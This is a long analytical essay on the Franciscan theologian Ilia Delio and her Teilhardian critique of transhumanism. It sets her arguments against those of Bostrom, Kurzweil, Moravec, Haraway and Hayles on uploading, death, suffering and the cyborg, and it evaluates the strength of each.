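# Ilia Delio on transhumanism, posthumanism and the cyborg

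## Ilia Delio, Teilhard de Chardin and the terms of the debate

Ilia Delio is an American theologian and Franciscan sister who writes about how modern technology is changing human beings and religion. She interprets these changes through the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who saw evolution as a movement towards God. Delio rejects most of the hopes of transhumanists, who want technology to carry human beings past ageing, suffering and death. She borrows heavily from critical posthumanists, who want to drop the idea that a human being is a separate, self-governing individual. She does not object to joining people to machines, and calls herself a "cyborg Christian". A cyborg, short for cybernetic organism, is a creature that combines the living and the mechanical.

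### Career and writings

Delio, a native of Newark, New Jersey, earned a doctorate in pharmacology at Rutgers and then one in theology at Fordham, and she now holds an endowed chair at Villanova, a Catholic university near Philadelphia, according to Villanova University's *The Josephine C. Connelly Endowed Chair in Christian Theology*. The university credits her with 22 books. Her earlier teaching posts included one at Georgetown, and her early essays on technology date from her years there.

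She also runs an institute, which she started in 2016 as the Omega Center, an online forum for Teilhard's ideas. In 2018 a trademark problem forced her to rename it the Center for Christogenesis. "Christogenesis" is Teilhard's word for the gradual birth of Christ through the whole course of evolution. In April 2026 it became the World Institute for Science, Religion and Culture. Delio explained in *A New Name, Our Next Horizon* that the old name puzzled and even alienated people outside Christianity. A month later, in *A Body in Transition*, she insisted that the new name does not abandon Teilhard's vision. William Eidle, a regular reader, was unsure, and asked in the comments how she meant to form people through Christogenesis without letting them know that Christ was involved.

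Delio has written about technology for about fifteen years. Her article "Transhumanism or Ultrahumanism?", published in *Theology and Science* in 2012 and quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, already draws her central contrast. In 2013 she wrote a short essay, *How Essential Is the Human Person?*, for Contending Modernities. In 2014 she wrote a series of columns for Global Sisters Report, a Catholic news site, including *Harnessing the energies of love*. That year she also edited *Humanity on the Threshold*, a collection of religious perspectives on transhumanism, with the Jesuit theologian John Haughey. Her memoir, *Birth of a Dancing Star: My Journey from Cradle Catholic to Cyborg Christian*, came out in 2019. In 2020 she published her main book on the subject, *Re-Enchanting the Earth: Why AI Needs Religion*, and the journal article *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished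 Universe* (Delio, 2020). Book chapters on transhumanism followed in 2022 and 2024. In 2026 she published essays on AI and education and then, in June, *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, a reply to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI.

Her tone shifted early in this sequence. In 2013 she left open whether transhumanism might be part of God's continuing creation. In 2014 she admitted in Global Sisters Report that her recent columns had "cast a shadow" on technology by dwelling on the weakening of human community, and she set out to make the positive case.

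### Teilhard's account of evolution

As Delio presents it, Teilhard began with a gap in Darwin's theory, in which natural selection accounts for bodies but leaves out mind. He responded by treating mind and matter as two aspects of one stuff, a position philosophers call dual-aspect monism. In his view, everything has an outside, where it attracts and combines with other things, and an inside, which is some degree of consciousness, however faint. The outside has "tangential" energy, which attracts things to each other, and the inside has "radial" energy, which pulls them beyond what they already are. Delio distinguishes this from panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere in nature, because she thinks panpsychism does not explain physical evolution well enough.

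As matter organises itself into cells and cells into nervous systems, the outside becomes more intricate and the inside deepens. Teilhard thought the universe generally moved in this direction, with life and mind tending to emerge wherever conditions allow. He described the human being as evolution become conscious of itself, because human consciousness can reflect on itself and a person knows that she knows.

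Delio gave her own definition of complexity, "the intensity of relationships", in the 2026 Sounds True podcast interview *Ilia Delio*. In her account, things break down, and what forms next is more unified and harder to break. The physics she offers in support is loose. She credits the laws of thermodynamics to Newton, and she reasons that new and more unified forms take up dissipated energy and so preserve it. Thermodynamics does allow order to grow in one place while disorder grows faster elsewhere, which is how a plant can grow in sunlight, but it does not push matter towards union. Natural selection doesn't either. It favours whatever leaves offspring, and many parasites have prospered by losing organs that their ancestors had. Complex brains and rich consciousness do seem to go together, but the claim that the universe is heading towards them is philosophical, and the rest of Teilhard's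 argument depends on it.

The noosphere, from the Greek *nous* (mind), comes next. Teilhard coined the word in the 1920s with his friend Édouard Le Roy. Living things had spread over the Earth and formed the biosphere, and he believed human thought was now forming another layer on top of it, a shared mind rooted in biological life and continuing it. He knew of radio and the first computers and thought such machines would speed up the process. He died in 1955, so Delio is extending his idea when she identifies the noosphere with the internet and social media. The extension is natural, but a network that carries messages between minds is not yet a shared mind, and she tends to move quickly from one to the other.

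Teilhard thought evolution depended on a principle that works inside nature but is distinct from it. He called this principle Omega and identified it with God. Omega is present in everything and is also the future towards which everything converges. Delio goes further and treats God as in some sense unfinished, an idea she also finds in Teilhard. In her view, as human beings reach a higher consciousness of their unity, God "becomes God in us". She calls this theogenesis, the birthing of God, and it is in tension with the Catholic doctrine that God is already complete.

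Delio is not entirely consistent about whether Omega is a destination. Talking to Sounds True, she made fun of the idea that it is like an Amtrak train reaching Washington, where everyone gets out because the line ends there. She prefers the image of a spiral, and says that people are "always omega-izing", arriving and departing in every moment. *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, the longer version of her June 2026 essay, gives a much more definite account of Omega as Christ, a personal centre of love on whom all consciousness converges. There she distinguishes Omega from the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. The writer Vernor Vinge used that term in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made it popular. Delio's argument with the transhumanists depends on the more definite account, because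 people have little reason to prefer one future over another if evolution is always arriving.

Teilhard thought of love as more than a feeling. For him it was the basic energy of the universe, the force that draws separate things into larger wholes without erasing them. His formula "union differentiates" meant that people become more themselves through the right kind of union, as friends often do. He also saw how convergence could go wrong. In Delio's account of him, connecting everyone without love at the centre results in totalitarianism, the domination of persons by the mass. Because more information would not supply that love, he wanted what he called "amorization", the kindling of love through the growing connections between people.

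Delio's case rests mainly on two further terms, *more being* and the *ultrahuman*. Teilhard distinguished well-being, which material progress can provide, from *more being*, which is growth in consciousness and union. Delio takes the distinction from Joseph Grau's 1976 study of Teilhard's ethics. A drug that adds ten healthy years to a life gives well-being, but it gives *more being* only if those years bring the person into deeper union with others and with God. The *ultrahuman* is Teilhard's name for humanity at that higher level, when people's minds and hearts are joined, partly through electronic networks, in a shared and more loving consciousness. An individual would not become ultrahuman just by living longer or becoming more intelligent.

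Some readers of Teilhard draw no such line. The philosopher Eric Steinhart argued in 2008 that Teilhard was one of the first to voice transhumanist themes, because he wanted technology to take humanity beyond the limits of its biology. Delio replied in the 2012 article that Teilhard wanted "to deepen the whole biological process of life", not to escape it. *Il fascino inquietante dell'ultraumano*, a study of Teilhard's reception in the Catholic Church, agrees with Steinhart and finds Teilhard's scientific and political thought perfectly in line with contemporary transhumanism. If welcoming technology as the next stage of evolution is enough to make someone a transhumanist, Teilhard was one, and so, arguably, is Delio, who headed one part of her 2020 article "Teilhard's Transhumanism". Her reading is stronger if transhumanism means the pursuit of longer and better individual lives, because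 Teilhard gave suffering and death a place in the growth of love, which is hard to reconcile with a programme for abolishing them.

### The two axial periods

Delio sets all this within a history of consciousness that she takes from other writers. The philosopher Karl Jaspers traced the roots of the present world religions to a single period, from about 800 to 200 BCE, which he called the axial period. According to a summary by Leonard Swidler that Delio quotes, people before then thought mainly in terms of community, ritual and the oneness of all reality. Axial people thought about the individual person, inner intention and a sharp division between this world and a transcendent one. In a 2025 essay for the Center for Christogenesis, Delio adds that they think in pairs: God and world, spirit and matter, saved and sinner. She ties the period closely to monotheism, a narrower view than that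 of Jaspers, who also included Confucius and the Buddha.

The second axial period is supposed to be happening now. Thomas Berry, a Catholic priest and writer on ecology, seems to have proposed the idea, according to *Gaia and a Second Axial Age*, and the theologian Ewert Cousins was the first to treat it at length. Cousins thought people should recover the collective and cosmic sense of tribal life, with all of humanity as the tribe, while keeping the critical self-awareness they had gained since. Delio says the shift began in the twentieth century. She attributes it to mass media, the new physics, ecological awareness and a global spirituality, and says the internet and AI are now speeding it up. Not everyone accepts that such a period has begun. Delio concedes that even the original axial age is a controversial idea, and she uses it as a heuristic, a model for finding a pattern in events.

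She also goes further than Cousins. In *The Convergence of Cultures and Religions*, Cousins (1999) expected the world religions to converge in a way that would transform their differences without abolishing them. Delio writes that the age of the individual is ending, along with the religious institutions that served it, and she told Sounds True that monotheistic religions are ending too. She often sounds as if she were replacing the modern self and its faiths, whereas Cousins was adding to them. A reader who finds his proposal sensible therefore still needs a reason to accept hers.

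### Transhumanism, critical posthumanism and the word "posthuman"

Transhumanism is an intellectual and cultural movement whose members want to use science and technology to enhance human beings and to overcome ageing, suffering and eventually death. They regard human nature as a work in progress that people may deliberately improve. Delio discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Kurzweil more than any other transhumanists.

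Critical posthumanists reject the "liberal subject", the modern idea of a self that is autonomous, bounded and in control of its own will. They hold that relations with other people, machines and other living things make persons what they are. Delio relies on Donna Haraway, who made the cyborg a symbol of crossed boundaries, and on Katherine Hayles, who studies how computing has changed ideas of the self.

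Transhumanists and Hayles use the word "posthuman" differently. Transhumanists mean a being enhanced beyond present human limits, and none exists yet. Hayles means a person understood as a network of relations that includes machines, which describes anyone with a phone. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), a historian of Jewish thought, lists "technological posthumanism" and "philosophical/cultural posthumanism" as separate subjects. Delio uses both meanings, usually without indicating which one applies. In the 2013 essay for Contending Modernities, the posthuman is a coming species, "techno sapiens", with a digitised body free of the limits of flesh. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, it is Hayles's networked person. Delio's June 2026 claim that billions of people are "already living posthuman lives" is false in the transhumanist sense and close to a truism in Hayles's.

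### The thesis of *Re-Enchanting the Earth*

In *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, Delio calls religion "the linchpin" of a future in which AI shapes intelligent life. She also thinks that AI can restore people's sense of the Earth as sacred, provided that new religious sensibilities guide it. She begins with mass extinction and pollution. Like the historian Lynn White, who argued in 1967 that the roots of the ecological crisis were religious, she blames a Christianity that put humans at the centre and taught them to look for their home in another world. In her account, religion and science separated after the Church's quarrel with Galileo, and religion stopped developing. People then turned to technology with the longings that churches no longer satisfied, for meaning, connection and even immortality. Delio thinks technology cannot satisfy these longings either, so religion and technology must come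 together, and religion has to change first.

Delio links religion to AI through a definition. She derives "religion" from the Latin *re-ligare*, to bind back, and takes it to mean whatever ties people to ultimate wholeness. She says AI aims at ever closer connection, and concludes that religion is at the heart of AI. This inference is hasty, because connection between devices and connection to ultimate wholeness may have little in common beyond the word. The definition also makes the thesis hard to test, because if any serious concern with the whole of life counts as religion, then anyone with a decent purpose for AI, even an atheist, is already supplying the religious linchpin. Her historical claim that people bring religious hopes to technology because religious institutions have failed them is more substantial, and evidence could count for or against it.

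Delio uses "AI" just as broadly. She applies it to computers, to the "electronically linked globe", and to the social media through which young people organise around causes, which she offers as a sign that technology is not cutting people off from one another. She also calls the transhumanist hope of moving minds into machines "shallow AI" and the posthumanist vision of connected persons "deep AI", so the term covers attitudes to technology as well as technology itself. The book appeared two years before ChatGPT, and much of its discussion of AI is about networks. By 2026 she often means something narrower. She told Sounds True that she works a great deal with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that they are "very good friends", and that she challenges what it tells her. A global network through which people reach one another is different from a program that answers them in place of another person,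 so evidence that the network brings people together does not show that the chatbot will.

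## Delio's case against transhumanism

### The transhumanist case

Transhumanists base their argument on Darwin's theory of evolution. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, writes that after *On the Origin of Species* people could plausibly see present-day humanity as an early phase of evolution. He adds that if human beings consist of matter that obeys the ordinary laws of physics, they should in principle be able to learn to change human nature as they change other things. Natural selection did little to prevent dementia in old age. People already interfere with its results by using glasses and vaccines, and transhumanists see no principled place to stop.

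Much of what Bostrom wants is modest compared with the movement's reputation. He wants to make enhancement safely available to everyone, and his examples include memory drugs, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine. He says transhumanism does not depend on the more radical technologies. His bolder argument is that biology confines people to part of a "larger space of possible modes of being", and that some of the lives outside that part may be extremely worthwhile. In his view, people cannot judge those lives from within their current limits, just as a dog cannot tell what it is missing in a string quartet.

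Delio takes her definition of transhumanism from one of its critics. In *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished Universe* she cites Bostrom's history for the statement that humans must "wrest their biological destiny from evolution's blind process of random variation". She had already used the same words, without quotation marks, in Global Sisters Report's *Are ecology and technology competing myths?*. The words do not appear in Bostrom's history. They come from *Transhumanism*, an attack on the movement by the political scientist Fukuyama (2004), who called its members crusaders. Bostrom (2004) answered him in an article also called *Transhumanism*. The sentence summarizes the idea tolerably well, but Delio's readers could easily conclude that Bostrom describes his own position this way.

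The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought evolution had fitted the human brain for villages of a couple of hundred people, and he looked forward to replacing brain cells with electronic circuits that have identical inputs and outputs. If a surgeon replaced one neuron with such a circuit, the neighbouring cells would receive the same signals as before, so the patient should notice nothing. The surgeon could then replace the remaining cells one at a time until no living ones were left, and it would be hard to say which operation killed the patient. Moravec held that a person is a pattern, which different materials can carry. If the pattern survives, he wrote, "I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly" (quoted in DeLashmutt, 2006, *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*).

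Bostrom describes another route to the same end. Scientists would scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps slice by slice, reconstruct its network of neurons, and run the network on a powerful computer. The resulting mind could have a robot body or live in a virtual world. He reports that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive.

Ray Kurzweil is the most confident of the three. He argues that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies better tools for the next, so the pace keeps increasing. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) quotes his prediction that eventually "our mortality will be in our own hands." According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he still expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, by 2029, as he has since 1999, and the singularity by 2045. He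 told Science Friday that most people now expect human-level AI sooner than he does.

He also predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining lives every year. He puts it at 2030 in his latest book, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), and has said 2029 for people who look after themselves. His record on such forecasts is worse. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen. Success with the first kind of forecast does not imply success with the second. Fast computers may suggest treatments quickly, but doctors may still need ten years or more to learn whether a treatment extends life by that long.

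Kurzweil's account of evolution also has a spiritual side. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, sets out its six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the singularity, and finally a universe that fills with intelligence and "wakes up". In this account, evolution produces ever more knowledge, beauty, creativity and love. Kurzweil notes that believers ascribe these qualities to God in infinite measure, and says that evolution approaches this ideal without ever reaching it. Wiley finds the scheme almost identical to Teilhard's, though Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions him. Bostrom does mention Teilhard, but says that such combinations of mysticism and science have not caught on among transhumanists. Delio's charge that transhumanism is a religion in disguise is therefore much easier to make against Kurzweil than against Bostrom.

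### Religious longing and the origins of technology

Delio's argument against transhumanism uses a historical claim from *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, that religion has stagnated and people therefore project their "religious desires onto technology", including the desire for immortality. Her best illustration is in *Harnessing the energies of love*, where she writes, "Transhumanists are about tomorrow and the church holds on to yesterday." The Vatican spent nine years studying whether to move the sign of peace, the greeting that worshippers exchange before Communion, to another point in the Mass, and decided to leave it where it was. Delio observes that smartphones and tablets changed daily life almost everywhere in the same nine years.

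This may explain why Kurzweil has an audience, but it explains the wish to escape death poorly, because that wish is much older than the stagnation. Bostrom begins his history with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who seeks a herb of immortality, and continues through the Taoists of ancient China and the alchemists of medieval Europe. Religion was flourishing and belief in an afterlife was common, yet people still looked for elixirs to prolong this life.

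Transhumanist hopes do resemble religious ones, at least in Kurzweil's case. Cole-Turner compares him with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical who argued in 1970 that Christ would probably return within a generation of the founding of Israel. Both men expect the whole cosmos to change soon and in stages. Even Bostrom admits that some critics found the early transhumanist gatherings cultish, and he says he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 partly to get away from that.

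A hope can have a religious origin and still come true. The alchemists wanted eternal life and gold and got neither, but they found new dyes and better ways of working metal along the way. Finding out which of their projects would work required studying the materials, not the alchemists' motives. Projection is also a dangerous argument for a theologian to use, since Sigmund Freud used it to explain belief in God as a wish for a protecting father. Delio answers that the longing has a real object, quoting Augustine's prayer that human hearts are restless until they rest in God. If Augustine was right, no machine will satisfy that longing, but a reader who doubts this has no reason to think that transhumanists are aiming at the wrong thing.

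Part of her objection does not depend on Augustine. Delio says that technology is supposed to bring a better life but brings "an extension of the same contingent life with some improvements". Someone who finds life empty at seventy may well still find it empty at a hundred and seventy. Bostrom could accept this and reply that he never offered a cure for emptiness. He wants people to use reason and evidence to address questions about their place in the world, and a longer life would give them more time to do so.

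Delio supports her account with the historian David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997). As she summarises it in Global Sisters Report, medieval monks and friars developed the mechanical arts to recover the likeness to God, immortality and dominion over nature that Adam lost in the Fall. The ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena believed that these arts could help restore Adam's perfection. In this tradition, Eve had caused the Fall, so women could have no part in restoring what was lost. Noble thought that Western technology had remained a masculine project, and Delio asks whether the church and scientists have been pursuing the same ideal all along.

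Noble's thesis fits medieval monks better than it fits Bostrom. The monks wanted to restore a perfection they believed had once existed, whereas Bostrom wants to explore forms of life that nobody has ever lived. His movement also included women. Bostrom's history records that the artist Natasha Vita-More led the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist group, and that the feminist and disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis contributed to the movement's official FAQ. Most of the other people it names are men, however, so Noble's point about who does the work still partly holds.

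Later in the same column, Delio argues that transhumanist technology could free people from the myth of Adam, with Donna Haraway's cyborg as the symbol of that freedom. So even on her account, the technology's origin as a way of restoring Adam does not determine its purpose.

Her 2020 article traces transhumanism to older Christian sources. In *Paradiso*, Dante coined the word *trasumanar* for the transformation of human beings whom God takes into his presence, and Delio cites scholars who trace the idea back to the letters of Paul. She also quotes the fourth-century bishop Basil of Caesarea, who called "becoming God" the highest of all desires. She concludes that transhumanism "as a concept originates in the Christian vision". But Dante's souls receive their transformation as a gift, whereas transhumanists intend to bring about their own. A Christian who accepts this history could just as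 easily welcome transhumanism as reject it. Delio mentions one writer who comes close to welcoming it, the historian of AI Daniel Crevier, who asked why God, having raised Christ in a new body, should not raise the dead in machines.

### Did Nietzsche inspire Bostrom?

According to *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished Universe*, Bostrom told the journalist Joel Garreau that Friedrich Nietzsche's writings were a vital inspiration for his life's work. Delio uses this to accuse transhumanists of misreading Nietzsche. Nietzsche's "overman", the higher human being of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, creates new values out of his own suffering, so abolishing suffering would make him impossible. She concludes that Teilhard's transhumanism is closer to Nietzsche than to Bostrom.

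In his own history of transhumanism, which Delio cites in the same article, Bostrom rejects the idea that Nietzsche was a major inspiration for the movement. He says that Nietzsche had in mind the personal growth of a few exceptional people, and that the likenesses are only superficial. He argues that transhumanism probably has at least as much in common with the English liberal and utilitarian John Stuart Mill, because it is concerned with individual liberty and the welfare of everyone who can suffer. Bostrom did read Nietzsche when he was young, as he says in Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*. He may well have told Garreau that the books mattered to him, but their influence on one reader is weak evidence of where the movement's ideas came from.

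Other transhumanists disagree with Bostrom. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, the philosopher More (2010) argues that Nietzsche directly influenced transhumanist ideas. More is well placed to judge, since by Bostrom's account he wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism. A reply, *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, supports Bostrom, noting that Nietzsche despised people who wanted to improve the human condition and called Mill a blockhead. Delio's charge of betraying Nietzsche therefore has some force against More but little against Bostrom, who is not betraying Nietzsche if he was following Mill.

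### Death and suffering

Delio wrote in 2014 that "There is no real evolution toward more being and life without death." She gave the full argument in the 2020 *Religions* article. Teilhard thought that creatures in an unfinished universe are still being formed and that some disorder is unavoidable during that process. He rejected the idea that humanity inherited guilt from a first couple. Delio adds the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston's picture of nature, in which each creature perishes so that others may live. For her, the cross shows God inside this process, suffering with creatures. A person who trusts that God is present can turn outward, and her pain becomes a source of love for others who suffer. Delio contrasts this response to pain with the transhumanist aim of abolishing it.

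The biological part of the argument is the weakest. Natural selection requires generations to replace one another, but Delio believes that human beings now evolve through electronic networks, where an idea can spread without anyone dying. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth* she calls this evolution Lamarckian, after the biologist who held that parents pass on changes they acquire during life. Fukuyama has a better version of the point. He says that mortality helps the species as a whole to adapt. A country might change very slowly, for example, if its rulers and professors never died. But that concern supports fixed terms of office at least as much as it supports leaving heart disease untreated.

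Suffering makes some people more loving and others bitter, and a two-year-old who dies of leukaemia has no time to grow from it. Compassion also moves people to relieve suffering, so it would be strange to preserve a disease for the sake of compassion. Delio does not want to do that. She counts "biomedical enhancements" among the ways technology improves life, and her examples of personal enhancement include pacemakers and knee implants. Nobody thinks a pacemaker takes away its wearer's chance to love, even though it postpones death.

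Delio therefore has to say which suffering medicine may remove and which it should leave, and she never does. Letting doctors treat disease but not ageing would not settle the question, because old people die of cancer, strokes and heart disease, which doctors already treat, and better treatment would gradually lengthen life. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a test to identify people who prefer an arrangement only because they are used to it. Suppose human beings naturally lived for five hundred healthy years. Would Delio recommend introducing decline at seventy, so that they might love more deeply? If not, she needs some other reason for thinking that the present span is about right.

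Transhumanists have also become more careful about what they want to abolish. Bostrom's 2005 printing of the Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's short statement of principles, listed "suffering" among the conditions to be redesigned. The 2009 version has "involuntary suffering", which leaves room for grief, hard training and other suffering a person would choose. Delio's description does fit Pearce, who wants to eliminate suffering in people and animals and have them live on "gradients of bliss".

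Delio's theological claim, that death is the way into the fullness of life with God, is not an argument against a longer life either. A believer who lives to a thousand still dies, and can presumably still enter that life with God. She is more persuasive about the attitude of people who cannot bear to die. She asks them to let go of the need to isolate themselves and control nature, and someone who spends every day monitoring his own blood may have less attention for his children. This is good advice however long people live, and a transhumanist could take it without giving up the research.

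### Uploading and the body

Delio complains of a "cyberplatonism" that puts the mind in virtual reality and leaves the body in physical space. In Teilhard's account, mind and matter have grown more complex together, and uploading seems to separate them. DeLashmutt, also a theologian, makes a similar complaint about Moravec, who treats the mind as software and assumes that body, world and community make no difference to what it is like to be someone.

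But a computer is also made of matter. If everything has an inside and an outside, as Teilhard thought, then an uploaded mind's outside is silicon, and perhaps a robot body too. His theory rules out only a mind without matter, which Moravec never proposed. To rule out a mind in different matter, Delio would have to show that consciousness like ours needs living cells. She makes this harder in *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, where she describes nature as "infinitely malleable" and asks whether AI might extend biological intelligence in a new medium.

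She could put the objection in practical terms. Hormones, the gut and the immune system all affect how people think and feel, so a scan of the neurons alone would leave out much of the person. Uploading a mind might then require simulating much of the body too. That would make uploading harder, perhaps much harder, but not necessarily impossible.

Delio quotes a passage from Moravec that supports a stronger argument, though she does not develop it. In it, he looks forward to making several copies of himself, letting each have different experiences, and then merging their memories with one another and with those of other people. If one scan can produce two people with equal claims to be Moravec, then preserving the pattern is not enough to preserve him, since he cannot be both. Moravec also expects "mental fragments" to combine and recombine in temporary associations, whereas Teilhard insisted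 that true union makes persons more themselves. A transhumanist can avoid both problems by giving up uploading and keeping to medicine, as Bostrom's milder agenda allows.

### Who would benefit

Delio also objects that the poor "are left by the side of the road" while the wealthy pursue life extension and personal enhancement. Fukuyama shares this worry. He argues that equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a common human essence, and that enhanced people might claim more rights than unenhanced people. He adds that the poorest countries would probably not get the technology, while people in rich countries might feel they had to keep up.

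Bostrom replies that transhumanists want enhancement for everyone. He sees little point in promoting extra height, which gives a person an advantage only while others lack it, but a better immune system benefits its owner however many people have one, and it also protects those nearby. The sociologist James Hughes has developed a "democratic transhumanism", in which governments regulate new technologies for safety and ensure the benefits reach people who could not otherwise afford them.

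Delio has reason to doubt these intentions. The early transhumanists of the Extropy Institute leaned libertarian, and a treatment that keeps rich people alive for an extra fifty years also gives them more time to accumulate money and influence. But her own example is dated. In 2014 she complained of the exorbitant cost of computers and smartphones, and by 2026 she was writing that billions of people live posthuman lives, which they could hardly do without such devices. Phones became cheap partly because manufacturers could sell them by the billion. Gene therapies may not become cheap in the same way, since their price will depend a good deal on patents and on what health services agree to pay for. In her 2020 article Delio warns that without religion people will be at the mercy of "a small powerful elite", but she does not explain how religion would affect drug prices.

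Her concern for the poor is also hard to reconcile with her defence of death. If people need death to grow, and extra decades add little that matters, the poor lose little by going without those decades. Their exclusion is unjust only if longer, healthier lives are worth having. Delio could reply that the real harm is that the rich divert money and attention from more urgent needs, such as clean water. That would be a reason to fund clean water first, but it would leave open whether anyone should live to 150.

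## Where Delio accepts the joining of human and machine

In transhumanism, Delio objects mostly to what people hope machines will do for them, and less to the machines themselves. She draws her reasons for welcoming machines largely from two American scholars, Donna Haraway and Katherine Hayles. Like Delio, both trained first in a science, Haraway in biology and Hayles in chemistry. Neither shares Delio's belief that evolution is heading towards God.

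### Haraway and Hayles

Haraway published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in *Socialist Review* in 1985. (Delio dates it to 1990, when an anthology reprinted it.) Many feminists at the time sided with nature against a technology they saw as male. Haraway thought they were accepting the division between nature and technology that had kept women subordinate, and she ended the essay by writing that she would "rather be a cyborg than a goddess". She argued that science had already worn away the boundaries between humans and animals, between organisms and machines, and between physical and non-physical things. The division between male and female depended on these boundaries, because men had long cast women as closer to nature and the body.

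Haraway's cyborg also has no story of lost innocence. Christians tell of Eden, a fall and a return, and Haraway found the same pattern in Marxism and psychoanalysis, which start from an original unity and hope to restore it. A cyborg has no original state to return to, so nobody can tell it what it was meant to be. Haraway didn't consider it innocent either. She called it the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, and she wrote about the women who assembled electronics for low wages in Asian factories. She thought the same technology might lead to total control of the planet, or to people who no longer feared their kinship with animals and machines. She offered the cyborg as an ironic myth for political use, not as a forecast.

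Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) starts from Moravec's proposal to move a mind into a computer, which she read as a nightmare. She wanted to know how intelligent people had come to believe in it. Part of her answer is the theory of information that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon measured the information in a message by how unlikely the message was. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, however much depends on it. This suited telephone engineers, who had to transmit messages regardless of what they meant. But the measure is also the same for ink, voice and electric current, and Hayles argued that this led people to think, mistakenly, that information could leave one body and enter another unchanged. Real information always has some material form, which for a human mind is a body that gets tired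 and has learned much of what it knows by moving around.

She also noticed how little uploading changes the modern picture of the self. The person who uploads himself is still the liberal subject, who will now own his mind forever. For Hayles, the posthuman marks the end of "a certain conception of the human", which mainly fitted people with enough wealth and leisure to think of themselves as independent. One of her examples of a different conception, taken from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, is a ship's navigation team. Some sailors take bearings, another plots them, and they work out the ship's position together with their charts and instruments. The sailors are still human, even though none of them does the work alone.

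### What Delio takes from them

In a hopeful column for Global Sisters Report in November 2014, Delio turned to Haraway, whose cyborg had no Adam in its past and so offered a way out of the myth that Noble had described. Delio predicted that as people extended their lives into technology, their brains would rewire, the biological limits of gender would loosen, and gender equality would "become normative". Her examples do not support this, since a woman with a pacemaker is still a woman and her employer can still pay her less. Haraway did not expect liberation to be automatic, because she thought the outcome depended on who controlled the machines. At the end of the column, Delio adds her own condition that people must develop technology with unity in mind, and this condition matters more than the rewiring.

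Delio also writes in the column that God has set things up so that "the creatures who transcend humans" in evolution are ones that humans design, and that humans transcend themselves by making them. Apart from the mention of God, this is close to the view of Moravec, who called intelligent machines our "mind children" and expected them to surpass us.

By August 2016, when Delio lectured at the Chautauqua Institution, a summer centre for lectures and the arts in New York State, she was combining hope and warning. According to The Chautauquan Daily's *Sr. Ilia Delio Warns Against Transhumanism Not Informed by Love, Spiritual Guidance*, she said that the cyborg signals the end of the autonomous self, and that what counts as human "is not and should not be self-evident", a view close to Hayles's. But she also described people who sit at a computer, connected to the entire world, and answer a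 knock on the door with "What do you want?" She worried about friendships that end with a click, because they leave no room for forgiveness. So connection does not by itself end the self's isolation, and may only make it more comfortable.

Delio also told the audience that early NASA scientists coined "cyborg" to describe spacesuits that carry oxygen. But the word comes from "Cyborgs and Space", a 1960 article in *Astronautics* by Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who worked at a psychiatric hospital in New York State. They argued against relying on such suits. They compared an astronaut who takes his air with him to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land, and wrote that the bubble bursts too easily. They proposed changing the astronaut's body instead, with devices and drugs that would work without his attention. Their example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that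 slowly injected chemicals.

The mistake matters because a suit can be taken off, whereas Clynes and Kline wanted to re-engineer the body itself for a place where it could not otherwise live. That is much nearer to Bostrom's enhancement than to Hayles's navigation team. But Delio would have liked their opening sentence, in which they called space travel a spiritual challenge as well as a technological one because it invited man to take an active part in his own biological evolution.

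In *Re-Enchanting the Earth*, Delio calls uploading "shallow AI" because it keeps the old individual and gives him better equipment, a reason close to Hayles's. In "deep AI", machines extend the body into relationships it could not otherwise have. Delio credits Hayles with the idea of extending relationships through electronic devices, and Haraway with insisting that kinship must also include the rest of living nature. She uses the phrase "ontology of the in-between" to mean that people become who they are in the information they share with others and with machines.

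These labels work better for classifying purposes than technologies. For example, a paralysed man may use a brain implant, one of the most invasive devices there is, to talk to his wife.

Delio also passes over a disagreement with Haraway. Delio says she widens posthumanism through "cosmic and relational holism", in which everything belongs to one developing whole. Haraway described cyborgs as "wary of holism, but needy for connection", and she distrusted any dream of gathering all the parts into "a higher unity". Teilhard's Omega is clearly a higher unity. Delio can answer that union, as Teilhard understands it, makes the parts more distinct, but Haraway would presumably ask who decides what the whole requires of them.

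### The cyborg Christ

The phrase "cyborg Christian" depends on Delio's claim that Jesus was a cyborg. She told Sounds True that a cyborg is "an admixture of natures", and she counts Jesus as one because he was divine and human. In her view everyone else is one too, because all people have a divine dimension, and many also have glasses or hearing aids. At Chautauqua she called Christianity a "cyborgian religion" and added, "don't tell the Vatican that." She also thinks a cyborg Christian should act as Jesus did, pushing at the boundaries of their community until everyone is invited.

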